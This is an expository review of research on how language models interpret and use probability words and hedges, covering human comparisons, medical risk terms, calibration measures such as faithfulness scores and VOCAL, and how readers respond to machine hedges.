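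On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. They agreed closely with people, and with each other, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word.

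The shift is small for the other words. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models put the two words an average of about 5 points higher. The same calculation gives about 4 points for "improbable" and "probable", and about 1 point for "very unlikely" and "very likely". The shift may be slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence for that was weak.

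Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model calls side effects "unlikely", a patient will assume a lower risk than the model attaches to the word. This follows only if the model attaches the same number to the word when writing it as when reading it. A shift of 5 points is also small compared with the disagreement among people, who have put "likely" anywhere from 50% to 95%.

Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent across attempts, but did not bring their numbers closer to people's. It also caused some odd mistakes. The small GPT-5.4 nano sometimes assigned 50% to "impossible", and at least once 90%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b assigned 1% to "almost certain" in one trial, because it had estimated how often anyone would type the text of the prompt.

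### Medical words

Models do not always attach higher numbers to probability words than people do. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker posed as patients that March and asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) what ten words about medical risks meant. They compared the answers with averages from studies of people and with the European Commission's definitions for side effects.

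| Word | People's average | Chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot | European definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4% | 2% and 6% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 19% | 18% and 21% | none |
| Possible | 43% | 30% | 14% and 56% | none |
| Common | 59% | 36% | 17% and 66% | 1% to 10% |
| Likely | 72% | 69% | 67% and 74% | none |

Here the chatbots' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" were close to people's, but their number for "possible" was 13 points lower than people's, whereas Petridis and colleagues found it 14 points higher. "Possible" has two ordinary meanings, so its number probably depends on which one the question suggests.

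A chatbot that interprets probability words as the public does can be wrong about text that follows the European definitions. Under those definitions, a "rare" side effect affects at most one patient in 1,000. The chatbots' average for the word was 4%, about 40 times that limit. A patient who asked one of them to explain a leaflet could be badly frightened, even though the chatbot's estimate would be lower than most people's.

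These figures come from a version of the test in which the chatbots had to give a number. When Jackson and colleagues let them choose whether to give one, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 94% of the time, Gemini 93%, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. The chatbots were less likely to give a number when the patient sounded anxious or the illness was serious. When they had to give one, anxious wording or a more serious illness changed it significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and probability word.

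### Inferring the number from choices

The number a model states for a word may differ from the number it acts on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, therefore inferred each word's meaning from the model's choices. They offered a model two lotteries with the same prize. One had a stated chance of winning, such as 60%, and the other had a chance described only as "likely". They varied the stated chance to find where the model chose each lottery half the time. If that happened at 72%, they took 72% as the model's meaning of "likely".

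The seven models, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked 14 expressions in much the same order but gave them different numbers. Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical chances in a standard set of gambles with words, matching them by the numbers each model had given. The models' choices still changed, and so did how strongly they seemed to avoid losses. The larger models changed less.

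This suggests that a model can treat "likely" as equal to 72% in one task but respond differently to the word and the number in another. The 14 available expressions could only approximate the original chances, though, so some of the change may come from imperfect matches.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Interpreting a probability word is harder for a model when it would itself rate the claim as true or false. If Maria believes it is likely that the capital of Peru is Quito, she is wrong, but "likely" still describes how sure she is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, could rate a speaker's certainty separately from the truth of the claim.

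In the first experiment, 94 people and ten language models read statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Across 14 uncertainty expressions, seven of the ten models agreed with the group of people more closely than the average person in the group did.

The team then tested true and false trivia statements. The number given to an expression should not depend on whether the speaker is correct, but the six best models gave the same expressions numbers averaging 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a check with 400 more statements, every model except the smallest, Gemma 2B, showed a significant gap of about 6 to 17 points.

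People also adjust a word's meaning to fit what they know about the event, as the weather forecasters did with "chance". But the task here was to judge what the speaker thought, so the adjustment was an error.

The error could affect summaries. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, which is false, and ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Readers of the headlines could no longer tell how sure the scientists in the passages were, though many would welcome the change.

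Newer models may be better at this. The 2026 test by Petridis and colleagues cannot show whether they are, because the test left out the speaker and the statement to isolate the meaning of the word.

### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models interpret probability words the same way they use them. They drew a number from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked what number the phrase represents. If a model describes 80% as "likely" and then assigns "likely" a probability of 72%, the error is 8 points. They ran this test 150 times on each model, five times for each of 30 drawn numbers.

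A model that ignored the starting number and returned random numbers would be off by about 33 points on average. Always returning 50 would reduce that to 25 points, so 25 is the more useful baseline for interpreting a model's average error.

Even a perfectly consistent model will make some errors if it has few words. Suppose its final answers take only $k$ different values. It does best if these are evenly spaced, so that each covers a stretch $100/k$ points wide. A number in that stretch is, on average, a quarter of the width from the middle, which gives a minimum error of

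$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{100}{k}=\frac{25}{k}$$

With five values, the minimum is 5 points, and with fifteen it is about 1.7.

| Model | Different values returned | Minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
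| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Fifteen of the 19 models beat the baseline of 25. The four that failed were Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, all of them small. With only 30 draws, always answering 50 could easily have produced an average error of 22 or 28, so these four were not clearly worse than a fixed answer.

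To test whether the four models' final numbers were related to their starting numbers, the team randomly re-paired each model's starting and final numbers 5,000 times. If the error was no smaller for the real pairs than for the shuffled ones, the words had carried no detectable information. This was true only of Mistral-7B, though Llama 3 8B was borderline. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano preserved some information about the starting number, but their errors were large enough to cancel the benefit.

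A low error shows only that a model uses probability words consistently. A model that called an 80% chance "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 80% would get a perfect score but mislead people. The best models did not have this problem because their readings were also close to people's.

### Writing: from a number to a word

Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 chooses probability phrases. They showed it measurements such as the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to choose one of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next specimen would be below a given height. GPT-4 did better than random choice, but it scored high on one measure by picking the same phrase for a series of rising probabilities, which never puts two phrases in the wrong order.

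A score for writing therefore has to check that stronger words go with higher probabilities and that the model uses more than one word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil designed such a score in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026). They simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. For each forecast, nine models chose one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast itself was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

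Two forecasts can give an event the same likelihood but differ in certainty. If one set of estimates of the chance of a flood lies mostly between 30% and 40% and another mostly between 20% and 50%, both centre on about 35%, but the first is more certain.

The score compares every pair of forecasts that received different words. A pair earns 1 point if the forecast with the stronger word has the higher true value, half a point if the values are equal, and nothing if the order is wrong. The share of possible points is then multiplied by a penalty for unused words:

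$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{pairs compared}}\times\frac{\log u}{\log 7}$$

where $u$ is the number of different words the model used. Suppose a model calls a 15% forecast "unlikely", a 75% forecast "likely" and a 65% forecast "very likely". Two of the three pairs are in the right order, and the penalty for using three words is 0.56, so the score is about 0.38. A model that uses one word throughout scores 0.

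| Model | Likelihood score | Forecast-uncertainty score | Same likelihood word when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

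GPT-5.4 had a nearly perfect likelihood score and always chose the same word for the same forecast. Consistency alone is weak evidence of a good likelihood score, since DeepSeek R1 7B was almost as consistent and had the worst score.

Low scores are hard to interpret because the penalty is severe. A model that used only "likely" and "unlikely", and never in the wrong order, would score 0.36, although a reader would learn a lot from its answers. A model that chose at random from all seven words would score higher, at about 0.5, even though a reader would learn nothing from its choices.

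The score also doesn't measure whether the words fit the numbers. A model could call a 5% risk "likely" and a 15% risk "very likely" without lowering its score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore compared the words with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41. On average, every model chose words that were too strong, although GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. The reading results would suggest the opposite, because a model that reads "likely" as a higher probability than people do should use the word only for higher probabilities. The two studies had only three models in common and used different standards, but the contrast is a reason not to infer how a model writes from how it reads.

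### Why forecast uncertainty scored so low

All nine models mostly used a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", to describe how certain a forecast was. The low scores are partly due to how the team defined certainty. It generated each forecast from a setting, ranging from 50 to 950, that works like the number of past cases behind the forecast, and it counted forecasts with higher settings as more certain.

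The models received only the 100 estimates, whose spread depends on the likelihood as well as the number of cases. With 150 cases, estimates around 5% have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of about 1.9 percentage points. With 550 cases and estimates around 45%, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points. The 45% forecast is much more certain by the team's definition, but its estimates are slightly more spread out, so a model that sensibly judged certainty by the spread would lose points.

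When the team rescored the answers by variance, the square of the standard deviation, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57, Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54, and GPT-4.1 mini from 0.23 to 0.46. The definition therefore explains a good part of the poor result, but 0.57 is still far below GPT-5.4's 0.96 for likelihood.

The penalty for unused words may explain some of the remaining gap. The simulated forecasts all have standard deviations between about 0.7 and 7 percentage points, so the phrase "completely uncertain" fit none of them, but a model that never used it still lost points.

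In another version, the team gave the models the most likely value and the number of cases directly, so they didn't have to work these out from 100 estimates. The scores did not improve. At least the smaller models therefore seem to have trouble with choosing the words, not with the arithmetic. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on likelihood.

### Languages, free prose and audiences

Most of these tests were in English. Tang and colleagues also asked their questions in Chinese, and the median number for "we doubt" changed by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. A common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which might explain such a large change.

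Readers of different languages also interpret models' hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers in seven languages, then asked seven to ten native readers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence an answer seemed to express. Italian and Hindi readers gave the weakest expressions higher numbers than readers of the other languages did, and Japanese readers gave the strongest ones lower numbers. Some of the difference may come from the expressions themselves, since GPT-5 mini wrote new ones for each language.

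Single words and fixed lists also leave out most of the ways ordinary prose expresses doubt. A chatbot can write "likely, although the records are patchy", put three hedges on one claim, or avoid probability words altogether. Ulmer and colleagues argue that most research on language models overlooks such subtleties in how people communicate doubt.

A pharmacist who knows the European definition of "rare" and a patient who doesn't will infer very different risks from the word. A chatbot might therefore have to interpret the word using that definition and then explain it to the patient as "fewer than one person in 1,000". None of these tests required a model to do both.

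### Why knowing what "likely" means is not enough

A model could pass every test of reading and writing probability words and still hedge its own answers uselessly. For example, it could understand "probably" correctly but put it before every date it gives, whether the date is right or wrong.

In a writing test, the prompt states the probability, but a model hedging its own answer must first estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and then word the answer to match. The estimate may be poor, or training may have taught the model to sound sure or cautious regardless of the estimate.

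It is also much easier for a model to learn what "likely" means than to learn which of its own future answers will be wrong. Surveys of probability words and tables like Kent's are widely available, so a model can learn that "likely" means about 70% the way it learns any other fact, but no text lists the model's future errors.

The reading tests still help researchers study how models use hedges themselves, because they give each hedge a number to compare with the model's internal confidence. Terranova and colleagues made that comparison using numbers that human readers had given to the hedges, and found that the models' hedges did not match their confidence in the answers.

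## Whether a model's own hedges track its confidence and accuracy

Researchers check a model's own hedges in two ways. They ask whether the hedges match the model's internal confidence, which is called faithful hedging, and whether hedged answers turn out to be wrong more often than plain ones. Hedges can pass either test and fail the other, as two imaginary models that give opening dates for bridges show:

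- One model hedges the dates that change when researchers ask again, but it is wrong about 30% of its hedged dates and 30% of its plain ones. Its hedges match its confidence and don't predict error.
- Another model hedges every date for a Portuguese bridge, though it repeats those dates each time. It is wrong about 60% of them and 10% of the rest. Its hedges predict error and don't match its confidence.

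*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a real system somewhere between these two. The system hedged according to its own uncertainty, so its hedges were faithful by design. But only 69% of the turns it hedged were errors, and it left some errors unhedged.

Someone deciding which answers to check needs hedges that predict error. For a developer trying to find the fault, it matters more whether the hedges match the model's confidence. If they do match but still don't predict its errors, changing the wording won't help, because the model's confidence is itself a poor guide to its accuracy.

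### Unprompted hedges and factual errors

Most tests ask the model to express its uncertainty, but users usually see the hedges it produces unasked. Sadi and colleagues reported on these unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* in November 2026. At the end of May, they put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma models (Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B).

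Each question had a full version and a shorter one that didn't name its subject. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its shorter version asked only about "this chief". Two raters sorted the answers by wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified (which included most plain statements) and assertive ("definitely").

The models attempted 1,169 answers. They hedged 24.7% of the wrong ones and 11.1% of the right ones, which implies these counts:

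| | Wrong | Right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All attempted answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but a reader would learn very little from the hedges. With 44.3% of the answers wrong, the reader starts with 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is correct. Knowing whether the model hedged lowers that to an average of 0.97 bits. The reduction of about 0.02 bits is a little over 2% of what the reader would gain if the model hedged every wrong answer and no others. The three-level rating had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

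Hedges this weak could help few readers decide which answers to check. A reader for whom an error is four times as bad as having to check has a checking threshold of 25%, and should check even the unhedged answers. The hedges change the best decision only for readers whose threshold is between 40% and 64%, for whom an error is about 1.6 to 2.5 times as bad as a check.

The questions with a missing subject should have been easy to hedge, since the models had to guess whom or what they were about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, up only from 22.3%, and that increase could be due to chance. They hedged 16.4% of their right answers, double the 8.2% on the full questions. A hedge was therefore weaker evidence of error when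 the subject was missing, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.7.

Several details of the study could have affected the result. Sadi and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting for three of the models and turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models. Working through a question first might reveal more reasons for a model to be uncertain. The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges. And the raters counted "likely" as qualified, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained a probability word.

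The labels also needed correcting, because the raters had marked as wrong many replies that only asked for missing information, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". An AI-assisted review moved 247 clarification requests and refusals out of the attempted answers. This was right, since a request for clarification makes no claim that could be wrong. It probably also lowered the measured value of hedging, because "I'm not sure" would otherwise have counted as a hedge on a wrong answer. The raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording, but they agreed completely after rereading their definitions and scoring all of it again.

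Larger commercial models did no better. *MRI-Eval* (May 2026) found that hedges predicted errors at about chance level (AUROC of about 0.5) in 5,460 free-text answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. There were plenty of errors to predict, since the models were right only 14% to 30% of the time on questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners.

This evidence is also limited. The author added a line naming the scanner to many questions, to stop models from replying that the answer depended on the equipment, and this cut hedged responses from 1.7% to 0.07%. AUROC can also understate how informative rare hedges are, because it counts ties as half. A model that hedged 5% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score only 0.525, even though every hedge would mark an error.

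Hedges can track accuracy much better when a system is built to use them. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model states what it knows separately from what a document says, and introduces its own knowledge with phrases such as "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, these claims were right 79.9% of the time under the weakest hedge, 41.7% under the middle one and 28.3% under the strongest. Differences that large could be useful to a reader. However, 67% of the model's answers contained no hedge word, so a reader would usually not see one.

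### Early tests of faithful hedging

The models that researchers tested in 2024 hardly hedged at all. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put factual questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models. A judge model rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence from 20 more sampled answers to each question. For an answer with a single claim, the score is

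$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

When the model's internal confidence is 60%, an answer that sounds 90% sure and one that sounds 30% sure both score 0.7, so the score penalises missing hedges and needless ones equally.

Yona and colleagues then averaged the scores with equal weight for every level of confidence, so that a model could not do well by being sure of most answers. A model that always answers plainly gets 0.5 on this average. Without special instructions, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them ever hedged.

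Asking the models to hedge helped a little. Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, on questions about people and works, many of them obscure. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions after seeing examples of good hedging, and most other scores were below 0.6. The models still hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and failed to hedge some that they gave inconsistently.

A model could score well on this measure by hedging every answer identically. Suppose the judge rated that hedge at 0.5 and the model's confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1. The gap between the two would average 0.25, so the model would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, even though readers would learn nothing from its hedges. The measure is good at catching a mismatch in a single answer, but a high average doesn't prove that a model hedges selectively.

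### The average confidence behind each hedge

A model could also fail such a test by giving hedges its own meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, a human judge would call the hedge unfaithful, but a reader who had learned the habit could still tell from it that the model was confident. Liu and Cohan looked for private but consistent meanings of this kind in May 2026.

They computed an average for each hedge. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences, and its internal confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value of "probably" is 0.7. In general, for a hedge that appears in $n$ sentences,

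$$\text{value of the hedge} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in sentence $i$, again estimated from 20 more samples. They calculated these values separately for each of 11 datasets and 13 models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, five Qwen3 models and two Llama models. They also treated the absence of a hedge as if it were a hedge, with its own value.

The values for Qwen3-32B show the main problem. PopQA consists of questions about people and works, many of them obscure. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect made-up material in another answer, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

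| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Within each column, stronger words mostly go with higher confidence, but the subject of the question affects confidence more than the choice of word does. For example, "possibly" on a science question goes with more confidence than "probably" on a question about an obscure film.

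Other models had similar problems. For GPT-5, the value calculated for a hedge on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 11 points when the sentences came from the same dataset and 26 points when they came from a different one. All 13 models had larger errors on a different dataset.

The values were also bunched together. Liu and Cohan measured their spread within each dataset by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and the ratios ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's ratio was 0.16, so if its hedges averaged 80% confidence, they would typically lie about 13 points from that average. The models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1, so they had more doubt than their words conveyed. The larger models seemed to have a few distinct levels of doubt within that narrow band.

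When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, 11 of the 13 models ranked the hedges less consistently across datasets. The average correlation between a model's rankings on different datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

One item can make this much difference when there are few words to rank. Suppose a model uses three hedges and ranks them in opposite orders on two datasets, for a correlation of −1. Adding unhedged sentences as a single item at the top of both rankings raises the correlation to 0.2, although the three hedges are as inconsistent as before. So for most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging was fairly stable, but the differences between individual hedges were not reliable.

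Unhedged sentences sometimes had lower confidence than hedged ones. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those with "most likely". This isn't necessarily a failure to recognise doubt, since the unhedged sentences may have contained more detail for the other samples to contradict. But the pattern would still mislead a reader who trusted unhedged sentences more.

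The instructions may explain some of the bunching. Liu and Cohan told the models to convey uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to provide only the hedged answer. A model could reasonably take this as an order to hedge everything. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, even though none of its other samples contradicted that answer. Liu and Cohan also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Their results therefore show how models behave when told to hedge, and provide little evidence of how often they would hedge without being told to.

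Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, found the same instability when they measured accuracy instead of confidence. For each hedge, they calculated how often a model was right when it used the word, then checked whether this predicted its accuracy on other questions. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, the predictions were off by an average of 8 percentage points within a dataset and 18 between datasets. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, which requires no record of earlier answers, the error was 17 points.

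The order of the hedges was inconsistent across datasets too, with an average correlation of 0.21. Liu and colleagues also criticised the models because almost none of their hedges corresponded to an accuracy below 10%. This criticism is less convincing, because most of the questions offered a few options or asked for yes or no, so a model that guessed would be right more than 10% of the time.

A hedge's value therefore depends heavily on the task, according to two independent studies that used different measures. Still, in the multiple-choice test by Terranova and colleagues, confidence inferred from hedges was better calibrated than stated percentages, though less well calibrated than confidence inferred from repeated samples.

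### Fitting numbers to a model's words

If a model uses words in its own way, a developer could work out what they mean from its record. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, do this with a method called VOCAL. It gives each hedge a number between 0 and 1, and an answer's confidence $c$ is the average of the numbers for all the hedges in it. VOCAL then adjusts the numbers to make the following penalty as small as possible across a set of marked answers:

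$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty is large for high confidence in a wrong answer and for low confidence in a right one. Suppose "I think" is the only hedge in 40 answers, and 28 of those are right. The penalty for these answers is smallest when the number for "I think" is 28/40, or 0.70. So in the simplest case, VOCAL computes how often the model is right when it uses the hedge.

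Many hedges are too rare for this to work well, so VOCAL adds a small penalty for giving very different numbers to similar phrases. It measures similarity by shared sequences of three units. If the units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar because they share four sequences, though they mean opposite things.

Duan and colleagues compared VOCAL with a table of human meanings for 115 expressions, compiled from earlier surveys. They gave several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, a list of such expressions to use, fitted the numbers on 300 questions per dataset and tested them on up to 1,000 others. VOCAL's largest gain over the human table was for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The table had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, because GPT-4o tended to use more confident expressions when it was wrong. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6.

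VOCAL also did better than two token-probability methods in five of six comparisons. For Qwen2.5-72B on SciQ, it scored 0.717, compared with 0.568 for the better of the two. On several datasets it did about as well as methods that need five extra samples per question, though some of those beat it on trivia. Unlike the other methods, VOCAL had the advantage of learning from marked answers to the same kind of question.

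Some of the fitted numbers are strange. For GPT-4o on SciQ, "I think" gets 0.71, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0, which would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong on science questions when it says "likely". More plausibly, the word was rare in the 300 training questions and happened to appear in a wrong answer or two. Seven other phrases, including "because" and "can", have exactly the same number as "very likely", probably because there was too little data to distinguish them.

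A strange number for an uncertainty word does limited damage to AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers and a rare word affects few of them. But a developer could not rely on that number to show users a percentage or to translate "very likely" into plain English.

The numbers also change between subjects. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" gets 0.003 on medical exam questions and 0.76 on science questions. Duan and colleagues tested whether a table fitted to one model worked for another, and on SciQ the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. They did not report testing a table fitted to one subject on another, but the two studies of hedges across datasets suggest that such a table would often fail.

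VOCAL is therefore most promising for a narrow product, such as one that answers questions about one company's insurance policies. The developer could grade a few hundred answers, fit the numbers and use them to decide which answers a person should review. A general chatbot gets questions on every subject, and its users see the word without the fitted number, so they won't guess that "very likely" from GPT-4o means 36%.

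### Too much, too little or in the wrong places

On short factual questions, models hedge too little and misplace the hedges they do use. The misplacement is harder to fix. Counts from *Wrong with Confidence* give a rough estimate of how much information readers lose to each fault, and the missing hedges account for the larger loss. Removing the 72 hedges on right answers would raise the information that hedging gives about correctness from 0.02 to 0.14 bits per answer. Keeping those hedges and adding one to each of the 390 unhedged wrong answers would instead raise it to 0.72 bits.

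That calculation depends on knowing in hindsight which 390 answers were wrong, and a model with that information could have corrected or withheld them. A hedge on a right answer can also be appropriate, because "probably" is the correct word for a claim with a 70% chance of being true, and most such claims are true. A missing hedge should count against a model only where the model had some sign of doubt, and the study did not measure internal confidence.

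Asking for more hedges does not solve the problem. In three studies, the request changed how often models hedged much more reliably than which claims they hedged. When Yona and colleagues asked for hedges in 2024, the models hedged more, but the hedges corresponded only weakly to their confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that asking for hedges improved calibration only slightly and inconsistently. The models Liu and Cohan tested hedged claims about which they had no apparent doubt.

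In examples from Duan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 hedged too much in one answer and too little in another. Asked how to bring on a sneeze, it wrote "I'm not completely confident, but I think" before suggesting a look towards sunlight, which was correct and was its answer in all five samples. On a medical exam question, it was "fairly confident" of a diagnosis that was wrong and changed from sample to sample. Raising or lowering the model's overall hedging rate would improve the hedging in one answer and worsen it in the other.

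Excess caution is easier to find on safety questions. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The answers contained a safety caveat 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a doctor, and 99.2% when the user claimed to be a patient who had just received a prescription. Some of the questions, such as those about ladders and grease fires, had nothing to do with prescriptions.

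A caveat such as "call a doctor if you feel dizzy" warns about a danger, not about the chance that the answer is wrong, so these rates are not direct evidence of too many hedges. Nobody judged whether each caveat was needed, and on questions about toxic gas many probably were. The figures do show that the same models can add a warning to nine answers in ten on one kind of question and leave three-quarters of their errors unhedged on another. The complaints that "AI hedges too much" and that "AI is overconfident" each describe only one of these habits.

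The evidence that models hedge more than they used to is thin. The five models of 2024 never hedged unless prompted to, while the five of May 2026 hedged about 17% of their attempted answers. These rates are hard to compare because the two studies used different models, questions and definitions of a hedge. Even a real rise from zero could hardly count as inflation, since the later models still gave many right and wrong answers without a hedge, and most of their hedges were on wrong answers.

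The evidence is less clear for the newest commercial models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. Better models make fewer errors, so they should need fewer hedges on the same questions, but their remaining mistakes could be ones they repeat confidently. Greater ability alone may not improve hedging, since hedges in MRI-Eval failed to predict errors for both the strongest and the weakest models.

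Hedging is even harder to measure in long answers. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long responses, notes that errors there are spread across many separate facts. A biography with 30 claims might contain four errors in different paragraphs. Researchers have to split such an answer into claims, check each one and decide which claims each hedge covers. The studies of factual errors described here mostly used answers of a sentence or two, so their hedging rates can't simply be applied to a chatbot's reports and essays.

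## How readers respond to machine hedges

A hedge is useful only if the reader acts on it. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, each check counted as a loss of 1 and relying on a wrong answer as a loss of 4. A reader who checked only the answers the selective speaker hedged lost 38 less than one who ignored the hedges and checked everything.

Uninformative hedges can do harm if the reader acts on them. Suppose a speaker hedges 40 of 100 answers at random, and 12 of the hedged answers and 18 of the plain ones are wrong. If each check loses the reader 1 point and each missed error loses 4, a reader who checks only the hedged answers loses 40 points on checks and 72 on missed errors, for a total of 112. The reader would lose 100 points by checking every answer.

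### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people react to hedges unrelated to accuracy. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to search the web. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The team had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four were right and four were wrong. For two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

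| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that the first person works better, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. They did differ in how willing people were to use the system.

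Random hedges could improve accuracy because they prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. The information that corrected their answers came from the web, and a hedge on any answer could have led them to search.

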